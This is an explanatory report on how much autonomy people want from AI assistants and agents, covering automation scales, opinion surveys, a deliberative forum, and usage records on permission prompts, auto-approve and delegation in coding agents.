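# How much autonomy people want from AI assistants: evidence from surveys, experiments and usage

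## What "autonomy" means in these studies and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a system that a person uses to get information or have work done. Some assistants can only answer questions. Others, called agents, have tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. An agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's involvement. Polling organisations, academic researchers and AI companies have all studied how much autonomy people want an assistant to have, but they have not always asked about the same thing.

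Suppose an airline has just cancelled a traveller's evening flight from Lisbon to Berlin. She has an agent on her phone that can read her email, search for flights and pay with her card. The question of how much autonomy she wants it to have has at least four parts, and she could answer each differently.

She might open the app and ask for another flight, or the agent might detect the cancellation notice in her inbox and start searching before she knows about it. In the second case the agent takes initiative, meaning that it starts to help or act without being asked. An assistant that takes initiative is proactive, and one that waits for a request is tool-like.

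Autonomy also applies to execution, meaning the work itself. The agent could list flights and leave her to compare and book them, or it could search, compare, fill in her passport details, pay, and move her hotel reservation by a night.

An agent that does all of this can still stop and ask before it charges her card, so approval is a separate matter. Stopping to ask like this is called a confirmation request. The request can cover a whole plan or a single action, and one that covers a single action is called a permission prompt. Some agents have an auto-approve setting that lets actions go ahead without permission prompts. An agent's default is what it does when the user hasn't chosen a setting.

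Finally, suppose she wants the 19:40 through Madrid, which leaves 35 minutes to change planes, and the agent estimates that she will miss the connection. If the agent defers to her, it books the flight anyway, perhaps after warning her. Otherwise, it books the direct flight at 07:05 the next morning or declines to book the Madrid one. Deference is different from approval, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to leave the person in charge. A traveller who can veto every flight the agent proposes may still have no way to get on the one she wants.

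A survey question about "how much" an assistant should do does not measure most of this. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults to imagine that an AI could do a task completely, then asked "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The five answers ran from none to the entire amount. The question is about execution, so someone who picks "the entire amount" for travel booking may or may not want to see the fare before the agent pays it.

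Wheeler and colleagues asked separately how much collaboration each task would need and how far the AI should take the lead. They drew another dimension, authority, from respondents' free-text answers. They use "authority" to mean whether a person can still approve, review or override consequential actions, so it covers both approval and deference. None of their rating questions was about initiative, so a respondent who wanted the assistant to keep watch and send alerts had to write that in.

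### Scales of automation

Engineers had scales for this long before chatbots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers share control of remote undersea vehicles, and is best known for its ten levels of automation. The table lists these levels in roughly the later, plainer wording on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, alongside the cancelled flight example.

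| Level | What the computer does | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller finds and books a flight herself |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | The agent lists every flight to Berlin |
| 3 | Puts the alternatives in order | It ranks the flights by price and arrival time |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends the 07:05 |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | It books the 07:05 once she taps "yes" |
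| 6 | Acts unless the human objects within a set time | It books the 07:05 in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts and always informs the human | It books the 07:05 and sends her the ticket |
| 8 | Acts and informs the human on request | It books the 07:05 and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts and itself determines whether to inform the human | It books the 07:05, and she may or may not get a message |
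| 10 | Acts and disregards the human | It books the 07:05 whatever she does |

The steps do not all measure the same thing. Levels 2 to 4 are about how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 are about approval, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards. The scale barely measures initiative. It assumes there is already a task, so an agent that starts searching unasked and an agent that waits for a request can both be at level 5. There is also no reason to think the steps are equally large. The traveller might well mind the move from 5 to 6 more than all the moves before it.

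Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed part of the problem by dividing a task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Rebooking the cancelled flight involves gathering schedules, seats and fare rules; analysing which connections are feasible and when each would get the traveller to Berlin; choosing the 07:05; and paying. Two travellers who both want the agent to do "half" of the rebooking may therefore want different agents. One might want it to search and then stop, while the other would rather choose the flight herself and leave the forms to it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A traveller with an agent spends less time comparing fares, and perhaps more time checking the agent's comparison.

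Another criticism is that on any single ladder, more automation has to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), addressing Sheridan and Verplank's levels specifically, treats control and automation as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a lot of both. Suppose the traveller has told the agent in advance to accept no connection under an hour and to spend no more than €200, and can undo any booking with one tap. The agent then does nearly everything while she keeps a good deal of control, a combination that is hard to place on any of the ten levels.

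It is also unclear how much the levels predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that the existing models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers find in practice. The levels therefore seem useful as a vocabulary for describing assistants, but they may not reliably predict how a person will respond to one.

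### The five user roles

Recent work on AI agents tends to use a shorter scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

As an operator, the traveller plans the rebooking and asks the agent for help with parts of it, such as a search or a summary of the refund rules. The agent may suggest a step but takes it only if she agrees. As a collaborator, she shares the planning with the agent. She might ring the airline about a refund while the agent looks for flights, and she can edit or take over its part at any point. As a consultant, she mostly answers questions. The agent leads and asks for her preferences, such as whether she would rather arrive late tonight or early tomorrow. She can request changes but may be unable to take over. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, for example because it needs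 her airline password, or when it needs her approval for something consequential, such as booking the 07:05 flight. As an observer, she can only read a log of what the agent is doing and press an emergency off switch.

The agent asks both the consultant and the approver questions, but the consultant's are open (what matters to you in a flight?), while the approver's come with an answer already filled in. Based on public information as of June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at the collaborator level and the coding agent Devin at the approver level.

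Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision and define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from capability, since a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also distinguish it from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator as a tool has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

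The roles capture execution and approval fairly well, though they tie the two together. They again miss initiative, since even at the operator level the agent may offer suggestions that nobody requested. Still, the scheme has caught on to some extent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five roles and ties stricter controls to the higher ones. It traces the history of such scales from the ten levels of 1978 through the levels of driving automation.

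Readers who compare studies need to check whose role a level describes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes scales that grade the tasks a system can perform, scales that grade the AI's role and scales that grade the user's. In one of them "AI as a consultant" is level 2, where the AI has a substantive part but only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme "user as a consultant" is level 3, and there the agent is the one in the lead. (The Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks at work by how much human involvement they call for, starts from the human's side as well.)

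### From describing agents to finding out what people want

Like scales, several methods of measuring autonomy can describe an agent without showing what its user wants. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the code that runs an agent for its impact and for the oversight it allows, without running the agent. Feng and colleagues propose a test with a person available to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with simple approvals, then with increasing help, until it completes enough of them. The help it needed at that point determines its autonomy level. This is in slight tension with their claim that autonomy is independent of capability, because a more capable agent will generally need less help. The test also measures the least human involvement an agent can manage with, which may be much less than its user wants.

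Evidence about what people want comes in two broad forms: stated preferences, which people report when asked, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from the choices they make when using an assistant.

Attitude surveys collect stated preferences by asking a large, often nationally representative sample general questions. For example, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite asked US adults about control over the use of AI in their lives. Surveys like this are the best way to learn how common a preference is, including among people who never use an assistant, but they show much less about what exactly people want. Respondents who want "more control" could mean a confirmation request before a payment, a privacy law, or a button that turns the AI off.

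Ratings of described scenarios are more specific. Wheeler and colleagues wrote 45 short task descriptions across nine areas of life, including one about finding and booking flights, hotels and transit. Each respondent rated nine tasks, one from each area, on the same set of questions. Because the same people rated every area, a difference between travel and personal finance, for example, can't be due simply to different people rating them. Comparisons between individual tasks are less reliable, since each task received fewer than 60 ratings on average. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and Wheeler and colleagues accept that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. Their respondents were also unusually familiar with AI.

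A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public, gives them balanced material and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. The second answers are a better guide to what people think after considering the issue, which many respondents to an ordinary survey will not have done. They are still stated preferences, though, and can depend a good deal on who wrote the material and what it included.

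In an experiment, researchers give people a task and vary something about the assistant, ideally at random, such as whether it pauses before it pays. Of these kinds of evidence, experiments are the best suited to showing that the pause itself made a difference. They can also record choices. Hornbæk's *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* describes a study by Roy and colleagues in which people operating a simulated crane had to choose between staying with the automation and continuing by hand. An experiment closer to the traveller's case is He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), cited by Wheeler and colleagues, in which 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for tasks that included booking flights and making online payments. The usual worry about experiments is that the stakes are low, because a participant whose agent books the wrong flight doesn't have to live with the mistake.

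Usage records cover real work, where mistakes have consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures how long the agent works before it stops, how often users switch on auto-approve, how often they interrupt, and how often the agent stops to ask a question. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, the researchers could see only individual uses of a tool. They had Anthropic's own model, Claude, rate nearly a million of these from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026.

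We have to infer people's preferences from such records. A programmer who turns on auto-approve may trust the agent or may be tired of clicking. Claude Code asks before each action by default, so a newcomer who approves everything by hand may be cautious or may not have found the auto-approve setting. Run length is also ambiguous, because a faster model finishes sooner without having less autonomy. Anthropic describes autonomy as emerging from the model, the user and the product together, which seems more realistic than treating it as the developer's decision alone. If that is right, every figure in the records depends partly on things other than the user's choices.

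The records are also partial. They cover one company's customers, and the Claude Code sessions are overwhelmingly software work, which people can test before they release it. Anthropic cannot observe whether a person later reviews the output of an outside company's agent. Conversely, Claude sometimes wrongly detected human involvement in a tool call, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

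These studies use different instruments to measure different parts of autonomy, so the evidence is consistent with four main readings. The first is that people want an assistant to ask before it acts. The second is that people hand over more of the work as they gain experience with an assistant. The third is that preferences depend on the task, so the same person may want an assistant to have a great deal of autonomy for one job and almost none for the next. The fourth is that people welcome unrequested help under certain conditions.

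## The case that people want to be asked first: surveys and public deliberation

On the first reading, most people welcome an assistant's help but want the final say before it does anything important. The traveller with the cancelled flight would let her agent search, compare fares and fill in her passport details, but would expect it to stop at the payment page. She would accept level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if she approves, but would object to level 6, where it acts unless she stops it in time.

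The case that people want to be asked first rests largely on the variety of studies that tend to support it, including national polls, an online survey across about sixty countries, a deliberative poll and a survey of people who work in software. Their weaknesses mostly differ, so a flaw in any one study can't explain the whole pattern. However, they all share the weakness of relying on what people say about themselves.

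### Accepting help and wanting control

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has the best sample of American adults on these questions. It surveyed 5,023 of them between 9 and 15 June 2025, from a panel it recruits by picking home addresses at random. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports two questions that are relevant to assistants.

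One question was how much people would be willing to let AI assist them with day-to-day tasks and activities. Only 13% said a lot, 60% said a little and 27% said not at all. The other question was whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives or were comfortable with the amount they had. Sixty-one percent wanted more, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable and 21% weren't sure.

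If 73% of American adults would accept at least a little help from AI and 61% want more control over it, at least 34% must hold both views, and the real overlap is probably larger. These are the people the first reading describes.

Pew also asked people how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives, and 57% said not too much or none. The question seems to fit AI that someone else has put in front of them, such as the summaries above search results, better than an assistant they chose to open.

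Few respondents probably had agents in mind. When Pew asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the first type of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named agents (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Pew has held back some questions from that survey, and those it has released include neither the control question nor the assistance question, so the June 2025 figures seem to be the latest for both.

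Public concern about AI has not eased since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Meanwhile, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in early 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). If people were wary only because AI was new to them, concern would probably have fallen as use grew. But these figures cover the whole population, so users could be growing less worried while non-users grow more worried.

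### Questions about approval itself

On 8 December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,187 UK adults which tasks on a list they would never trust AI to do, and 72% chose acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action. Fewer people ruled out financial decisions (64%) or operating a vehicle without human oversight (62%). Even among those aged 18 to 24, who use AI most, 56% said they had little or no trust in AI to make decisions or take actions.

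Only 42% said they would never trust AI to make travel decisions. So at least 30% of the sample ruled out unapproved action but not letting AI make travel decisions. One possible explanation is that these people might let an agent choose a train to Berlin, as long as it asks for their approval before booking.

The 72% who object to an agent acting without approval presumably include people who want nothing to do with AI, as well as people who would happily use an agent that asks first. In a related YouGov poll that same week, 37% of UK adults said they hadn't used AI at all in the past year. The share who want an agent that seeks approval must therefore be smaller than 72%, perhaps much smaller.

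The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics, around eight in ten respondents preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting, even if that makes them slower. The results come from the 2025 sixth round of Global Dialogues, the project's series of international surveys, which focused on AI agents. Participants in the series are recruited through the online panel Prolific, and they answer questions and discuss them in sessions of 15 to 60 minutes.

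This is better evidence than most poll questions about control provide, because it attaches a drawback to being asked. A respondent can tell Pew that she would like more control without giving anything up. But "slower" is vague, and the summary paraphrases the question, so it is hard to know what respondents pictured. A ten-second pause before a payment is easy to accept, but the traveller might feel differently if the request arrived while she was asleep and the last seat was gone when she woke up.

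General distrust of AI doesn't seem to explain the result either. When the Collective Intelligence Project compared people's trust in various institutions and services, AI chatbots ranked second, behind family doctors and well ahead of elected representatives and civil servants. People can evidently think well of a chatbot's answers and still want it to ask before it moves their money. Even among those who used AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error.

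How far these results speak for the world is a separate matter. The Collective Intelligence Project describes the sample as stratified and representative. A paper from within the same organisation is less generous. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compares each round's participants with the world's population by country, gender and age. The sixth round had 1,037 participants from about 60 countries. Its gender balance was almost perfect, but around two thirds of the sample would have had to come from different groups for it to match the world on all three characteristics together. (No sample of a thousand could match fully, because there are too many groups to fill.)

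Researchers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculates that the weighted sixth round is about as informative as a random sample of 202 people. A result of 80% would then have a margin of error of between five and six percentage points, which still leaves a large majority. The people missing from the sample altogether are a bigger worry. Hadfield finds that the surveys severely underrepresent rural populations, and weighting can't supply the views of people who never join an online panel.

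Two figures from the consultancy EY give a rough idea of the size of the minority who don't need to be asked first. *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports that 14% of UK consumers are comfortable with fully autonomous AI, though 74% have used AI recently. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits* reports that 16% of respondents worldwide say that in the past six months they have used AI systems that act for them without human intervention. The first figure is weaker evidence about assistants than it seems, because "fully autonomous AI" could suggest a driverless taxi as easily as a shopping agent. The second is about people's own behaviour, and it suggests that even if most people want to be asked, many millions don't insist on it, at least sometimes.

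The largest recent survey is less useful here because none of its headline results on AI, which cover use and worries, are about agents or approval (DSIT, 2026). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology collected answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, which may be one reason people would want to check an assistant's work.

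### AI that makes decisions about people

A large US survey addressed a different question, though its results appear to support the first reading very strongly. The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by Rutgers University researchers, surveyed 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It asked about five kinds of decision: whom to hire, whom to lend to, whom to admit to college, whom to release on parole and who should get a medical procedure first. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, for each decision, fewer than one in ten would leave it to AI alone. Roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) said AI should have no part in it.

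These are decisions that an institution makes about a person, whereas an assistant acts for the person who uses it. If a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, the human who could have the final say is a loan officer, and the applicant may never get to approve anything. She might want the officer to check every case but let her own agent pay her bills without asking, or the reverse.

Refusal also looks more common in the Rutgers survey, where about half of respondents would keep AI out of these decisions entirely, than in Pew's, where about a quarter would refuse its help with their daily tasks. The comparison is only rough, because the surveys asked different questions and the Rutgers sample was drawn by quota from an online panel. Still, it is a reason not to count the Rutgers figures as support for confirmation requests.

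The Rutgers respondents distinguished between AI that helps with a decision and AI that makes it. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist as long as it didn't make the final decision, several times the share who would let it decide alone. People who draw this distinction when an employer uses AI may well draw it when they use AI themselves, but the survey didn't test that.

### What people say after discussing it

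People who have never seen an AI agent book a flight may tell a pollster that they want to approve every step because it sounds prudent. Deliberative polls give people time to reconsider that first reaction, and the main one so far is the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held the Forum in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people took part, in nationally representative samples from the United States and India. They received briefing materials on agents, discussed them online in small groups, and questioned experts in live sessions. Academics and civil society groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the materials for balance and accuracy. Participants also answered survey questions about how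 companies should design agents, including their guardrails and user controls.

Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But in discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as having to get the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes people as more open to agent autonomy when they had such controls.

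This is probably the most important finding for the first reading, because the Forum's participants seem to have treated approval as a condition for handing over the work at all, rather than as a limit on how much the agent does. Suppose the traveller would never give an agent her card details if it could spend money without asking. If it has to show her the fare and wait for a "yes", she lets it do the entire rebooking. Confirming takes her a few seconds and saves her an hour of comparing flights. In that case, being asked makes her willing to delegate more, and an assistant that dropped the request to save time might end up with less to do.

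Participants also wanted agents to ask about their cultural norms, not only about actions. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to their culture over standardised ones, but they wanted agents to learn these norms from them directly rather than infer them from location or language. Asking about norms is closer to the open question an agent puts to a "consultant", in Feng and colleagues' terms, than to a permission prompt. For instance, an agent might ask whether the traveller avoids flying on a religious holiday before it lists flights.

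The Forum's evidence has several limits. Stanford's and Meta's summaries describe the findings in words and give no percentages from before and after the discussion, so they show roughly where people ended up but not how many changed their minds. The findings also pair approval with privacy safeguards, which makes their effects hard to separate. Saying "I would accept this if it asked me first" in a discussion is also weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Finally, the companies had an interest in learning that people would accept agents in finance and medicine, although a company trying to move quickly might prefer to avoid the condition people attached.

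Discussion can change opinions about AI. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that after an earlier forum in several countries, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and in some countries many more saw benefits in AI. Participants at the 2025 Forum had heard the case for agents and still wanted agents to get their approval before the last step. If learning about agents tends to make people warmer towards them, that preference is harder to dismiss as a first reaction to something unfamiliar.

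### People who already work with agents

A few hours of discussion are not the same as using an agent every day. A sceptic could say that people will stop wanting to be asked once they find out how tedious it is. Programmers are a good group to check, because they started using agents early and their agents ask a lot of questions.

In late April 2026 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Even so, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

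Over the same period, the share of people who strongly agreed that concerns about accuracy were a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. Most respondents still kept control even as agents became much more common and somewhat less worrying. This is some evidence against the sceptic's view, at least for the first year or so of widespread use.

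This is less awkward than it looks, for two reasons. Stack Overflow describes the 63% as a share of "technologists", and 41% of its respondents did not use agents at work. If the non-users answered this question too, many of those who "never" let an agent run on autopilot may have had no agent to run. Employers' rules also affect the answers. A developer whose company forbids unapproved changes to its systems will report blocking them, whatever she would choose for herself.

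The word "entirely" also matters. A programmer might let an agent write and test code for an hour without permission prompts, then read the result before it goes live. She could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that she never lets it run entirely on autopilot.

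## The case that people hand work over as they gain experience: usage records

Most of the professionals in Stack Overflow's survey said they rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot. But records of how programmers use agents suggest that they loosen their control as they gain experience. The second reading is based mainly on these records.

On this reading, wanting to be asked first is largely a beginner's preference. The traveller approves every step the first time her agent rebooks a flight. By the twentieth time, she knows that it finds sensible connections and spells her name correctly, so she lets it make the booking and stops it only when she sees it choosing the wrong airport. She has moved from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale to something like level 6, which, on the first reading, she would refuse to do. She still has control, but she now steps in only when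 she sees a reason to, instead of approving every action.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from coding agents.

### From approving to interrupting

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which groups users by how many sessions they have had. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily, but the share would also rise gradually if individual users switched suddenly at different times.

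Interruptions rose with experience too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic defines a turn as the agent's work from a user's message until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Trusting an agent more can lead people to interrupt it more, because once they stop approving each action, they have to interrupt to object. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix the way an online shop calculates tax. With permission prompts on, the agent stops before each edit, so if it is about to change the wrong file, she can say no without interrupting it. With auto-approve on, she has to notice the mistake and halt the work herself. Some of the extra interruptions by experienced users are therefore probably the same objections that newer users make at the prompt.

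Anthropic gives a similar explanation and adds that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in. It also concedes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Both trends are averages across users, so they could come partly from different people, with some auto-approving everything and rarely looking while others watch closely and interrupt a lot.

The reasons people interrupt agents give some support to the idea that they are still supervising. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Other interruptions are weak evidence of supervision. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

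Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it does this more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to get approval for an action. So users who turn off permission prompts may still get questions from the agent quite often, mostly about what they want.

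The comparison between new and experienced users has a selection problem. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These people may have been keener to delegate from the start, and those who disliked the agent presumably left long before their 750th session. To show that experience itself leads people to loosen control, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time, which it doesn't do in its published curves.

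### How long the agent works alone

If people hand over more as they gain experience, agents should also run for longer before they stop. In the same study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

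Better models could explain this increase without any change in what users want. Anthropic thinks they are only part of the explanation, because the increase was smooth across model releases. The company suggests that heavy users were also building trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks, or because people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

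An influx of beginners might also hide a change in the typical turn. Still, a trend seen in one turn in a thousand is weak evidence about most users.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures track one workforce as its tools improved, so they don't contradict the finding that more experienced customers interrupt more often than newer ones.

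### Turning the prompts off

A person who changes a setting has made a more deliberate choice than one who lets a long turn run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing the agent to run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

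Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. 62% of users had at some point either bypassed all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

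These are large numbers for a product that originally asked before every action, and they are probably the strongest evidence for the second reading. But they may overstate how much autonomy people meant to give. A programmer who is tired of approving the same test twenty times a day might allow all Python commands without realising that this also lets the agent delete a folder. She wanted fewer prompts, but she may still have wanted one before a deletion.

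People can choose the same autonomy setting because they trust an agent or because they are tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust in the agent, time and fatigue. They also cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, which would let them skip an approval prompt while giving up less control.

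Usage records will be harder to interpret from now on because the default has changed. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", where an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which paid human reviewers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. New users whose agents run without permission prompts may therefore never have chosen that setting, so the June figures are among the last in which running without prompts usually required a decision by the user.

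### Who decides what

The number of approval prompts a person sees is a crude measure of how much work she has handed over, because she can approve every command while leaving all the thinking to the agent, or dictate the whole design without approving any commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure who does the thinking in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

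For each session, a model reads the transcript, lists the meaningful decisions, and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Suppose a programmer writes, "Let customers pay by bank transfer, and stop when the tests pass." She has decided what to build and when the work is done. If Claude then picks the files and writes the code without consulting her, those decisions count as Claude's.

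On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. People can delegate this much and still keep a good deal of control, because they seem to make most of the choices about what they are trying to achieve. Similarly, they accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

The percentages depend on what the model classifies as a decision. A choice of file name might count as much as one about the program's structure. The method also can't distinguish users who left a decision to Claude on purpose from those who never noticed there was one to make.

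In the same study, a typical session had about four turns. The agent took around ten actions per user message on average, such as reading a file or running a test, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Messages from experts also led to more work, about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output each, compared with about five actions and 600 words for messages from novices. Claude rated each user's apparent expertise, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom.

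Much of that gap seems to come from other differences between novices and experts. When the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with a raw difference of around 140%.

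Expertise here also means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent. An accountant who has never written any Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules the script must enforce. The finding therefore supports a related claim, that people can hand over more work when they know what to ask for and can recognise a bad result. Novices have less reason to hand work over, because only 15% of their sessions ended in verified success (success backed by evidence such as passing tests), compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

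### Bigger jobs and more agents

OpenAI's records for Codex, its agent for coding and other work, show people handing over larger pieces of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of the individual users they sampled made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more. By May 2026, the share was 70.2%. For requests estimated to take eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

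In May 2026, the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over the large job first and then ask for smaller refinements, much as experienced Claude Code users let the agent work and then step in.

However, these comparisons are between months, so they mix the effects of people learning to delegate, new users arriving and models improving. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. A larger job also doesn't necessarily mean more autonomy, since a user might ask for eight hours' worth of work and still approve every command.

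Approving every step is harder when several agents run at once. In the week in June 2026 that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time. Among OpenAI workers, only 10.7% never did, and about 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week. These workers have unlimited use of the tool and are encouraged to experiment, so their behavior is a poor guide to what most people want today, though it may indicate what people do once the obstacles are gone.

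Anthropic's employees seem to have reached a similar point. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, their interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which suggests that they still want to know what the agents are doing. But nobody can check every step of that much work, so their looser control could reflect limited attention as much as preference.

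### Beyond coding

Few people use agents this way. In mid-2026, fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's products had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users with accounts through an organisation. For people who don't use agents this way, the closest evidence comes from chatbot use.

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking (seeking information or advice), doing (wanting the chatbot to produce something or perform a task) and expressing (sharing a view or feeling). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced the first large study of this kind in September 2025. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that 52% of conversations were asking, 35% doing and 14% expressing.

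OpenAI's newer release, *From asking to doing* (2026), found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, where asking was still the largest category. Despite the title, that figure compares two settings rather than two dates. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's October 2026 data that work, where doing is more common, has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests. Practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%, while writing has dropped from 34% to 21% since July 2024, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026).

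The data don't show that people have become less keen to delegate. They leave out Codex and company accounts, so some of the missing work may have moved to agents. "Doing" is also a weak sign of autonomy, because a person who asks ChatGPT to draft an email normally reads it and sends it herself.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) does follow individuals over time. It found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a running total can't go down. Both figures show that people find more uses for the assistant, but not whether they supervise it less.

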